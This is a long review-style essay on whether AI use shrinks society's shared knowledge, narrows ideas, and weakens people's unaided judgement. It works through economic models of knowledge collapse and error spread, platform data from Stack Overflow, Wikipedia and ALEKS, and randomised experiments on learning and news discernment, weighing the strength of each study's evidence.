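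People's effort to learn produces both kinds of knowledge at once. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient, which her employer pays her to do, and also adds a little to medical knowledge, which she isn't paid for. The AI in the model gives advice only about individual cases. Because that advice partly replaces her own effort, she makes less of it, and less new knowledge reaches everyone else.

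### How the shared stock shrinks

The model follows a stock of general knowledge, X, from one period to the next. X measures how precisely the public knows something that everyone needs to know (technically, it is 1 divided by the variance of the public's error). Each person chooses an amount of effort, e. Together their effort adds a flow of new general knowledge, k, which is proportional to e and to the number of people who share what they learn. Meanwhile the world changes, by an amount Σ² each period, so old knowledge goes out of date. The stock in the next period is:

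X(t+1) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X(t) + k)]

Effort raises the public's precision from X to X + k. Uncertainty is the reciprocal of precision, so it falls to 1/(X + k), and changes in the world then add Σ² to that uncertainty. The public's new precision is therefore 1/(1/(X + k) + Σ²).

Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and people's effort adds 2 units of knowledge per period. The stock of knowledge settles at about 3.58, where new knowledge replaces what goes out of date. Then AI arrives, and people put in far less effort, adding only 0.2 units per period. The last column of the table gives the chance of getting the general part of a problem right, which in the model means being within one unit of the true answer.

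| Period | Stock of general knowledge (X) | Chance of getting the general part right |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.58 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.74 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.27 | 87% |
| 3 | 1.98 | 84% |
| Long run | 1.32 | 75% |

Over a third of the loss comes in the first period, and the rest comes more and more slowly. Acemoglu and his co-authors don't say how long a period is. Each period brings a new cohort of people, so the decline would take decades if a cohort is a generation of doctors, but the equation doesn't require a cohort to be a generation.

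### When less knowledge leads to less effort

The example holds the flow at 0.2, but in the full model people make even less effort as the stock shrinks. They choose e so that the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit:

e^(α − 1) = c × G(X) × g(Y)

The left side is the burden of effort, and α determines how steeply it rises. On the right, c is a constant and G(X) is the chance of getting the general part right. Y is how precisely someone knows their own situation, including what the AI tells them, and g(Y) is how much a little more precision would help. The AI's accuracy, τ, is part of Y. As τ rises, g(Y) falls because there is less left to find out. A smaller stock of general knowledge also discourages effort, because details about a patient are less useful to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

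The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), measures how strongly people respond to a change in the reward for effort. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 2%. In the example, the chance of getting the general part right eventually falls from 94% to 75%, which cuts the reward by a fifth. Effort would then fall by a further 37% with an elasticity of 2, or 75% with an elasticity of 6. This lowers the stock again, which lowers effort again. If AI supplies nearly everything people know about their own situations, so that g(Y) hardly changes, the stock ends up at about 0.96 with an elasticity of 2 and falls to zero with an elasticity of 6.

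The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, or α − 1 = 1/4. When the stock is already small, halving it cuts the flow needed to maintain it to a quarter, since there is less to keep up to date. Halving it also cuts the reward for effort by about 29%. At an elasticity of 4, effort then falls to a quarter, in proportion to the flow needed. At an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

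If α − 1 is above 1/4, the stock of general knowledge recovers from any low point and settles at a single level, which better AI lowers. If α − 1 is below 1/4 and AI is not too accurate, the stock has two stable levels, one high and one zero. Between them is a tipping point, and a society that starts below it loses its general knowledge even if the AI never changes. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, only the zero level remains, so a slight improvement in AI could eventually cause a society to lose its entire stock.

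### Better advice now, worse decisions later

Suppose that before AI, people have a 94% chance of getting the general part of a problem right and an 80% chance of getting their own situation right, so they get both right about 75% of the time. AI raises the second figure to 95%, which immediately raises the chance of getting both right to 89%. Once the stock of general knowledge has fallen to 1.32, that chance is only 71%, and at 0.96 it is 64%. Their great-grandchildren therefore make worse decisions than people did before AI, even with excellent advice from AI, though they also spend much less effort.

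None of these people has made a mistake. A doctor who refused to use the AI would treat her patients worse and add almost nothing to the shared stock of knowledge, because she is one of thousands. Acemoglu and colleagues find that long-run welfare rises with AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls, and that a regulator could in theory raise it by adding noise to the AI's advice. If the stock of knowledge was too low, the regulator would suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt the stock, and then allow advice up to a fixed level of accuracy.

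Few patients would want a regulator to make their medical advice worse on purpose. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) add that no developer has an incentive to degrade its own product, and that governments competing over AI are unlikely to agree on a limit. They prefer the model's other remedy, helping people share what they learn. Since k depends on both effort and sharing, a society would lose nothing if people made half the effort but shared what they learned with twice as many others.

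### How much depends on the assumptions?

I expect most readers to doubt the assumption that advice about an individual case is worthless without general knowledge. A patient who knows no bacteriology can still benefit from an app that tells her which pill to take. If case-specific knowledge has even a little value of its own, people always have some reason to learn about their own situations, and their effort keeps adding to the stock of general knowledge. That stock could then fall a long way, but not to zero.

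In the model, there is also no reward for adding to general knowledge. Real societies pay researchers to do it, and many people write free guides because they enjoy it or want recognition. If public funding kept the flow in the worked example at 0.2 whatever everyone else did, the stock would never fall below 1.32. Professional rules can also help. Acemoglu and his co-authors note that requiring a minimum number of years of medical training makes doctors' effort less elastic.

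The basic version of the model assumes that AI creates no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the weakest assumption and point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. If AI added 1.8 units per period in the worked example, it would exactly replace what people had stopped contributing. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include a steady supply of new knowledge from AI. The stock then no longer falls to zero, but more accurate advice about individual cases still lowers it. They expect AI to discover most where something can check its answers mechanically, as in games and formal proofs. In fields where checking is slow or expensive, they think AI is more likely to recycle its own output.

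AI could also help people share what they know. A doctor might use it to turn a difficult case into a published report she would not otherwise have had time to write. She might also spend the time she saves on harder problems, which could add more to general knowledge than the routine cases did. The outcome depends on how much effort people withdraw and where it goes, and the paper does not estimate either. An elasticity above 4 is a strong response, since a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by more than a third.

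In the model's equations, the AI's accuracy stays fixed, so a society can lose its general knowledge while its AI works perfectly. Kallel and El Louadi describe an eventual decline in the quality of AI advice as the model's most distinctive prediction, reasoning that AI systems learn from what people know. That decline is plausible, but it is their addition and not part of the original model.

The model describes a loss of knowledge but not of critical skill, because everyone in it follows Bayes' rule exactly, however little they know. A loss of knowledge would probably weaken judgement too, since people use background knowledge to estimate how strong a piece of evidence is. Someone who knows nothing about drug trials, for example, wouldn't know that a trial of 12 patients is weak evidence. The model doesn't include this effect, so the claim would need separate support.

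### What happened on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia?

Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer one another's questions in public, is a good place to look for the decline in sharing that the model predicts. According to Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. This comparison makes it hard to attribute the fall to a general loss of interest in programming or in question-and-answer sites. The decline has continued since.

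Lyu, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and others report a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute. The difference between subjects is useful evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because a general decline of Wikipedia would affect all of them.

Chatbots, then, probably reduced public sharing on Stack Overflow, but that doesn't show how much knowledge programmers lost. Many questions on such a site repeat ones that somebody has already answered. If those are the questions that moved to chatbots, the shared stock of knowledge is hardly any smaller. The programmers who still post might be asking the new and difficult questions that add most to it. To find out, researchers would need to count how many questions had no earlier answer, before and after ChatGPT.

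The discussion may also have moved to places researchers can't see. Companies keep internal wikis, and AI developers can train new models on private chats, so some of the knowledge may still reach other programmers. Kallel and El Louadi regard this as the main difficulty in interpreting the data. But the public can't correct a company's private records as easily as an answer on Stack Overflow, so a society could become worse at correcting errors even if no knowledge disappeared.

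A large, visible drop in contributions can come with a small loss of knowledge. In the worked example, whose numbers are invented, a quarter less new knowledge would reduce the flow from 2 to 1.5. The stock would fall from 3.58 to 3.19, and the chance of getting the general part right would fall from 94% to 93%, before any further fall in effort.

### Can a society know as much but hear fewer ideas?

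Acemoglu and his co-authors use "knowledge collapse" to mean the disappearance of general knowledge. Peterson had already used the phrase for a "progressive narrowing over time", as quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026). In Peterson's account, people turn to AI because it is easier to use than alternatives such as libraries, and so become less likely to come across ideas outside the range it usually offers. A fact could still be available in a library even though nobody has heard of it.

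AI could lower a society's knowledge partly through model collapse, in which rare information is lost as models are trained on other models' output. Suppose 2% of the documents about a drug mention a rare side effect. A language model trained on them may mention it in fewer than 2% of its answers, and a second model trained on those answers may mention it less often still. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that a slide into uniformity isn't inevitable, because developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the original human data and adding AI-generated text alongside it.

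The same narrowing can happen without retraining, because people repeat AI's ideas in their own writing. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of films before writing an article about the best movie of all time. She writes every word, so AI-text detectors would find nothing, but ChatGPT chose the films. The next writer who searches the web finds her article and treats it as a second opinion. Journalists have long copied from Google's top results, with a similar effect, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

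AI-assisted text is already common in places where readers expect a human source. Liapis and Panagopoulos collect estimates that people used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and on up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases by the end of that year. These figures don't show whether AI changed the ideas in the text, since a scientist may only have asked for help with her English. Liapis and Panagopoulos also summarise experiments that are more relevant. In one, writers who could get ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but that were more alike. In another, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

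The experiment with stories helps explain why nobody has a reason to stop using AI. Each writer gets a better story, and the loss of variety is noticeable only when someone reads all the stories together.

Less variety makes shared mistakes more likely, but having fewer ideas can also be an improvement. For example, patients benefited when doctors stopped disagreeing about whether to wash their hands. Homogenisation lowers epistemic capacity when it removes ideas regardless of how good they are, or when nobody is left to notice that the surviving idea is wrong. Studies that count the variety of words or topics can't distinguish harmful homogenisation from the beneficial kind.

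Institutions also lose information when everyone's writing looks alike. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a government agency that invites comments on a proposed rule. Its officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared and knew the subject. Once anyone can produce such a letter in a minute, officials can learn much less about the writer from it, even if they are as skilled as before and every letter is honest and comes from a real person.

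People can also resist the narrowing. Rogers' paradox, from anthropology, is the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off on average, because copied knowledge goes out of date and fewer people check it against the world. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can copy from an AI system that itself learns from the population. The paradox persists unless people learn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails. This works only where people can tell that an answer was wrong, as a programmer can when her software crashes.

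### Can people and AI lock in a false belief?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when AI learns from people who have been learning from AI. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that hospital waiting times are getting longer. The developer trains the next version on conversations like hers, and the new version tells her the same thing. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, although it partly reflects her own opinion. She then repeats the claim to the chatbot with more conviction, and later versions are trained on that.

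Their mathematical model has N members, one AI system and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same quantity. The people keep collecting their own evidence, and they exchange beliefs with the AI but not with each other. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means that the other's belief counts as much as one's own. The group settles on the truth if (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is no more than 1. Above that, confidence grows faster than new evidence comes in, and errors in the early evidence become permanent. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just over 0.1.

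How easy that condition is to meet depends on how the AI combines its users' opinions. If it gave each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, which would leave it about as confident as one average user, the condition would become λ₂ > 1. People would then lock in an error only if they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also prove only that the group never reaches the exact truth. It could still end up very close if the early evidence was good.

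In one simulation, a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority". The same model played the authority, which knew only what those people believed. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people, the group's beliefs gathered near one extreme. It is hard to know how well this result applies to humans, because the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority and never received new evidence.

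Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of ideas in people's own messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

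The researchers call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. I would be even more cautious about using it to draw conclusions about beliefs. A user who once asked a chatbot about religion, abortion and immigration, and now asks only about immigration, has narrower conversations, but her opinions may not have changed. Researchers could learn more by randomly giving some people a chatbot that retrains on their conversations and others one that doesn't, and testing how both groups respond to evidence against their beliefs.

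### When do errors spread faster than people correct them?

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add conversation between people. Their model tracks E, the average error in what people believe, and Q, the error in what AI tells them:

E(t+1) = m × E(t) + b × Q(t)

Q(t+1) = γ × Q(t) + (1 − γ) × E(t)

Here m is how much of people's error survives a round of sharing and checking, b is how much of the AI's error reaches them, and γ is the weight of the AI's previous error when the AI is retrained. Errors die out if m + b is less than 1.

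For example, suppose people catch or forget 20% of errors in each round, sharing multiplies errors by 1.1 because striking mistakes spread easily, and 30% of people's information comes from AI. Then m = 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.62, and b = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Their sum is 0.86, which is below 1, so errors shrink.

By Bos and Bosi's own condition, a society whose errors would die out without AI doesn't need stronger filtering of AI content as it comes to rely on AI more, although they conclude that it does. Without filtering, m + b is a weighted average of two numbers, one for information from people (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 in the example) and one for information from AI (0.8). If errors die out without AI, the first number is below 1. The second is always below 1, because people catch some of the errors and the AI in the model repeats them without multiplying them. The average is therefore below 1 too,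 so errors still die out however much people use AI. In a society where gossip makes errors grow, more AI could stop them growing.

In the model, AI can still do lasting damage if it has a fixed bias that retraining never removes. In the example, people's average error would then settle at about 0.63 times the AI's, whereas without AI it would fall to zero. Filtering out half of the AI's error would halve the lasting error. A mistake at a few platforms that everyone follows does more harm than one at the edge of the network.

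The result depends most on how much people check. If they caught only 5% of errors per round instead of 20%, m + b would rise from 0.86 to 1.02, and errors would grow instead of dying out.

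## Do people who use AI judge worse without it?

People who ask a chatbot about every doubtful headline get less practice at judging headlines themselves, and might become worse at catching errors. In randomised experiments, people who had just used AI for fractions or reading exercises did somewhat worse than others once it was taken away. The evidence that the same happens with news is much weaker, and comes mostly from one study of 67 people.

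Cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to a tool, usually improves performance at the time. Afterwards, people may do worse without the tool because they missed practice that would have improved their skill or lost some of the skill they had. They may also keep the skill but become less willing to make the effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this could happen. If a tool finishes every task in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take less time, and working alone feels harder than it used to.

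With AI, people can hand over their reasoning too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. A student does this when she pastes a whole problem into a chatbot and copies the solution.

### Fractions and reading comprehension

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants were given 15 fraction problems, and some could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. They removed it without warning for the last three problems, which were the same for everyone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

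The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, which everyone attempted without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
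| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying answers. As a result, they excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. If none of the excluded people would have solved any of the last three problems, counting them would lower the solve rate to 55% for the AI group and 54% for the control group.

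Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and using the results to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of the two groups (12% and 13%). The gap shrank to 6 points, or about one more unsolved problem for every five or six people. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small difference in skipping could easily be.

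The reading experiment is the most relevant to news, because news readers also have to work out what a text means. After only five questions with GPT-5, the AI group solved a smaller share of the remaining questions than the control group did, by 13 percentage points. The researchers counted answers given in under five seconds as skipped, and by that measure the AI group also skipped more questions.

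In all three experiments, the difference in skipping is about half as large as the difference in problems solved. If the people who skipped problems could have solved them, around half of the loss came from less effort rather than less ability. That would be less worrying for judgements people care about. Someone who is paid the same whether or not she solves a fraction problem has little reason to struggle with it, but she might try harder to find out whether a medicine is safe for her child.

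The rest of the gap could exist because the AI group had practised less, not because anyone lost a skill. The control group had just worked through a series of similar problems, and people get better at fractions with practice.

### Does it matter how people use AI?

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with access to AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the last three problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the control group. This suggests that AI harmed performance only when people used it mainly to get answers.

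The comparison isn't randomised, though, because people chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the problems, 12 points above the control group, who also worked without help. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, although the three easy problems at the start didn't reveal a difference. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated than average. They fell 11 points below their own score on the easy problems, while the control group stayed level, but unmotivated people might lose interest over 15 minutes even without AI.

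A school experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers decided which kind of AI each group got. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school math students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran for four 90-minute sessions at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023.

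Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes an experiment in which one group of students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another group used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only their usual materials. While students had AI, their grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. After the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than the control group's. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss.

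The design of an AI system can therefore determine whether its users suffer a clear loss or little to none. The results also show that how well people do with AI is a misleading measure of how much they learn. Students' grades during practice more than doubled with GPT Tutor, but the main benefit Bastani and colleagues report for their later, unaided work is that GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm.

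In other studies, students learned more with AI than without it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. They also improved more than those who got help written by human tutors, but that difference could be due to chance.

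Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, studied something closer to political judgement by asking 270 secondary school students how a community should respond to climate change, a question that involves both evidence and values. A third of them investigated it with an AI assistant that asked questions, asked for evidence and raised objections, but did not make the decision for them. Another third did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and the rest had ordinary lessons. All three groups improved on worksheets they completed before and after, and the AI group improved most.

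This study is weaker than the school experiment in Turkey. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each kind of lesson, so differences between teachers or classes may explain some of the result. The AI assistant also took students through the kinds of steps the marking scheme rewarded, such as comparing options and considering who would be affected. But the group with printed questions worked through the same steps and improved less. Within the AI group, students who more often checked the AI's claims against the sources made larger gains, though better students may simply have checked more.

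These results show that using AI can build a skill, but not that it usually will. Liu and colleagues' participants were free to ask GPT-5 for hints, but most asked for answers. The students in Greece had a supervised lesson, a briefing on how to check the AI's claims and an assistant that wouldn't decide for them. Adults who ask a chatbot about the news have none of these unless they seek them out.

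### Learning about politics from a chatbot

Some of the most reassuring evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) first reports a survey of 2,499 people conducted after the 2024 general election. It estimates that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot in the week before the election for information relevant to their vote.

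They then ran an experiment with 1,147 other people in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of the subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated the statements again. Research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, about equally with either tool. Chatbot users took around 10% less time.

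A further experiment with 1,711 people tested versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to be sycophantic or persuasive. The sycophantic version was told to support whatever the user already believed. People who used these versions gained as much knowledge as people who used the ordinary one.

The evidence that chatbots and search are equally good is less precise than the paper's title suggests. Research improved knowledge by 0.26 on the study's scale, and the estimated advantage of chatbots over search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Taken at face value, this range means chatbots could be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance which differences would be too small to matter, and they report that the plausible range contains all of them. To show that two methods are equivalent,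 researchers normally need the reverse, with every difference in the plausible range being too small to matter.

The experiment is good evidence against the fear that chatbots make people believe political falsehoods. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* goes further and says there is little sign that a shift to AI will lead to widespread degradation of political knowledge. But the researchers tested what people believed about subjects they had just looked up, not how well they could judge a new claim by themselves. Someone who accepted every answer without thinking would do well if the answers were right. Both groups also used a tool, either a chatbot or a search engine, so the experiment couldn't detect a loss of judgement that both tools might cause.

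### A month of judging news with AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge news by themselves after using AI. The 67 participants, from the US and UK, took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they first judged whether four news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with a picture, and half of the items were fabricated with AI. Participants then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged some new items without the chatbot.

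The conversations raised accuracy by 21.3 points on average, in line with other evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs. But people didn't carry this improvement over to new items. Their accuracy without the chatbot was 15.3 points lower at the end of the week 4 session than at the end of the week 0 session.

Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting judgement, because two weeks had passed since the previous session. By week 4 it had fallen by 6.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the fall could be due to chance. After a month of discussing news with a persuasive chatbot, people showed no sign of judging news better on their own, and it is unclear whether they judged it worse.

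Rani and colleagues infer from the steeper fall at the end of sessions that people briefly became dependent on the chatbot, or tired, and then partly recovered before the next session. But the two falls differ by only 8.5 points, and their margins of error imply a margin of roughly 12 points for the difference, so it may be due to chance.

The margins are wide because each person judged few items. One extra mistake out of four lowers a person's score by 25 points, and the whole group made at most 268 of these judgements at the start of each session.

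The more serious problem is that no group did the same sessions without the chatbot, which would have shown how much accuracy falls anyway. By the third 40-minute session, people may have been bored and clicking quickly, or the new items may have happened to be harder. Tiredness at the end of a session can't explain the fall by itself, because people would have been tired in week 0 too. It would have to affect them more each session, as it might if they were losing interest in the study.

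Boredom is a less plausible explanation because people became worse at recognising fake items, by about 13 points every two weeks, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. If boredom had made them guess at random more often, they should have got worse at both. A growing tendency to believe everything would have made them worse on fake items but better on real ones. The pattern looks more like a loss of discernment, unless people were already so good at recognising real items that they had little room to improve.

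The study can't show whether people would notice the chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers removed the six items out of 55 that their system got wrong before the study began. That made trusting the chatbot the best thing participants could do. They changed their minds in 81% of the conversations where they had started out wrong, and kept their opinion in 99% of those where they had started out right.

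Rani and colleagues also looked for kinds of conversation that were associated with better judgement afterwards. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on fake items once they were alone, though slightly worse while they had its help. This fits the results from schools, but the correlation is weak (0.29) and is one of many the researchers calculated. If they had tested 20 kinds of conversation that made no difference, they would still expect about one result this strong by chance.

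### Ten years of data from a mathematics platform

To find out what happens outside experiments, in ordinary study, Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot within seconds, with graph problems, which require the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to time spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared.

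Researchers analysed 3.2 million study records from 2015 to 2025. Over eleven quarters, the relative time spent on word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. It didn't measurably change among Grade 5 students, aged ten and eleven, who probably had less freedom to use AI.

The researchers also checked college placement tests. Students' relative time on word problems fell by 11.6% on unsupervised tests but didn't change on supervised ones. If students had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too. Together, these results are strong evidence that students used AI, though the researchers never observed them doing so.

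The evidence that students learned less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests between 2020 and 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by an estimated 25% relative to the odds for graph problems. A fall of that size would take students from getting 70% of word problems right to about 64%. The confidence interval includes anything from almost no fall to a fall to 57%.

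In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85% instead. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain why results rose in one setting and fell in the other. That seems too strong, because the two changes could have different causes. The rise shows that students used AI during unsupervised tests. The fall under supervision could have another cause, such as schools spending less time on word problems. Cheating would hide such a fall in the unsupervised tests.

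The study records and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who hurried through their homework were the ones who did badly later. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. It is still plausible that copying answers made students learn less, especially since Bastani and colleagues found the same thing in a randomised experiment. Rismanchian and colleagues also state that calculators and search engines caused no comparable loss, but their data don't test this.

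### Do heavy users of AI think less critically?

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people of different ages and levels of education. More frequent users of AI tools scored lower on measures of critical thinking and did more cognitive offloading. Younger people relied on AI more than older people did and had lower critical thinking scores.

These correlations can't show that AI caused the difference. People who dislike thinking hard may be more attracted to AI. Younger people may use AI more because they grew up with computers, and may score lower because they have less experience. Gerlich's analysis suggests that offloading links AI use to weaker critical thinking, but the same correlations would appear if people with weaker critical thinking handed over more of their work and so used AI more.

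The measurements add some doubt. They included self-assessments as well as performance tests, according to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025). People also don't always report their AI use honestly. Rismanchian and colleagues mention a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of using AI denied it.

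Gerlich found that heavy AI users scored lower on critical thinking than other people. We would expect this if AI weakened critical thinking, but also if it had no such effect and appealed most to people who were already weaker at it. If heavy users had scored as well as everyone else, it would be harder to believe that AI was already doing widespread harm to critical thinking.

### Can weeks of use tell us about years?

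Small losses can't keep adding up at the same rate. If every 15-minute session with AI lowered people's success with fractions by another 6 points, they couldn't solve any after 13 sessions. Accuracy at the start of Rani and colleagues' sessions fell by about 3.5 points every two weeks. If that rate were real and continued for a year, accuracy would fall by 91 points, to far below what people would get by guessing. Any real loss must level off or reverse at some point, and short experiments can't show where.

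We also don't know how long the losses last. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and acknowledge that the effect might disappear within hours. But they cite a randomised experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using AI to help them. This suggests that people can lose a skill they have already mastered, but the study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline.

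*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between longer and shorter uses of AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because the paper compares different studies instead of following the same students for longer.

The ALEKS records cover the longest period, and the gap in study time kept growing for almost three years. But the gap could have grown because more students started using AI, even if no individual student relied on it more from year to year. The estimated 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer comes from a model that assumes steady change after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show that the loss was still growing at the end of the period.

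The long-term effects probably depend on how much people have already learned. A 50-year-old who has compared newspapers all her adult life might quickly recover the habit after a few months without it, but a 12-year-old who always asks a chatbot may never form it. Some researchers in medical education call this "never-skilling", as distinct from losing an existing skill. A two-year study of adults could find almost no decline even if children were learning much less than their parents had.

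### Do losses in mathematics carry over to news?

Mathematics experiments mainly measure whether people can carry out a procedure with a known answer. Judging a news report depends more on background knowledge, recognising reliable sources and being willing to check, so someone could forget how to divide fractions and still know that an anonymous post is poor evidence.

Reduced willingness to make an effort is the effect most likely to carry over to judging news. In Liu and colleagues' reading experiment, people skipped more questions after using AI, which suggests that the effect isn't confined to arithmetic. Someone who gives up on a difficult passage might also give up on comparing two accounts of a protest. But the participants were answering test questions for a flat fee, and nobody knows whether they would do the same with a news story that mattered to them.

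People may also lose much less practice when they use AI to check news than when they use it for schoolwork. A student who gets an answer from a chatbot skips a problem her teacher would otherwise have made her solve, but few people have to check the news. Someone who would have scrolled past a dubious headline loses no practice by asking a chatbot about it, and that may be the only check she makes. If she would have used a search engine instead, the British experiment suggests she will learn about as much either way.

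People also learn less from practice with news, because they rarely find out they were wrong. Liu and colleagues showed participants the correct solution after each mistake, whereas someone who believes a false report may keep believing it for years. If reading the news unaided doesn't teach people much about judging it, they have less to lose by using AI.

On this reasoning, the people whose judgment could decline most are those who check claims often and get corrected when wrong, such as reporters, editors and researchers. Everyone else relies on them, but they are a small part of the population, so a study of ordinary news readers would include few of them.

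## Why might nobody notice the decline?

A newspaper editor who catches fewer errors than she used to may think her reporters have improved. She sees only the errors she catches, so she can't tell from their number whether her reporters are making fewer or she is missing more.

The editor has misjudged her own skill. People might also miss a decline because they don't notice what influences them, or because nobody recorded how well people used to judge. Experiments give fairly good evidence that people fail to notice influences on their opinions. The evidence that they misjudge their own skill is mixed, and the idea that societies forget how well they used to judge is based mostly on an analogy with fishing.

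### Do people know how well they judge?

In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked some people to look up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and asked others not to use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The searchers rated themselves higher, although they had learned nothing about those subjects, even when the comparison group had read the same explanations that the searchers found. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own knowledge. Chatbots might encourage this mistake more than search engines do, but the experiments took place years before ChatGPT.

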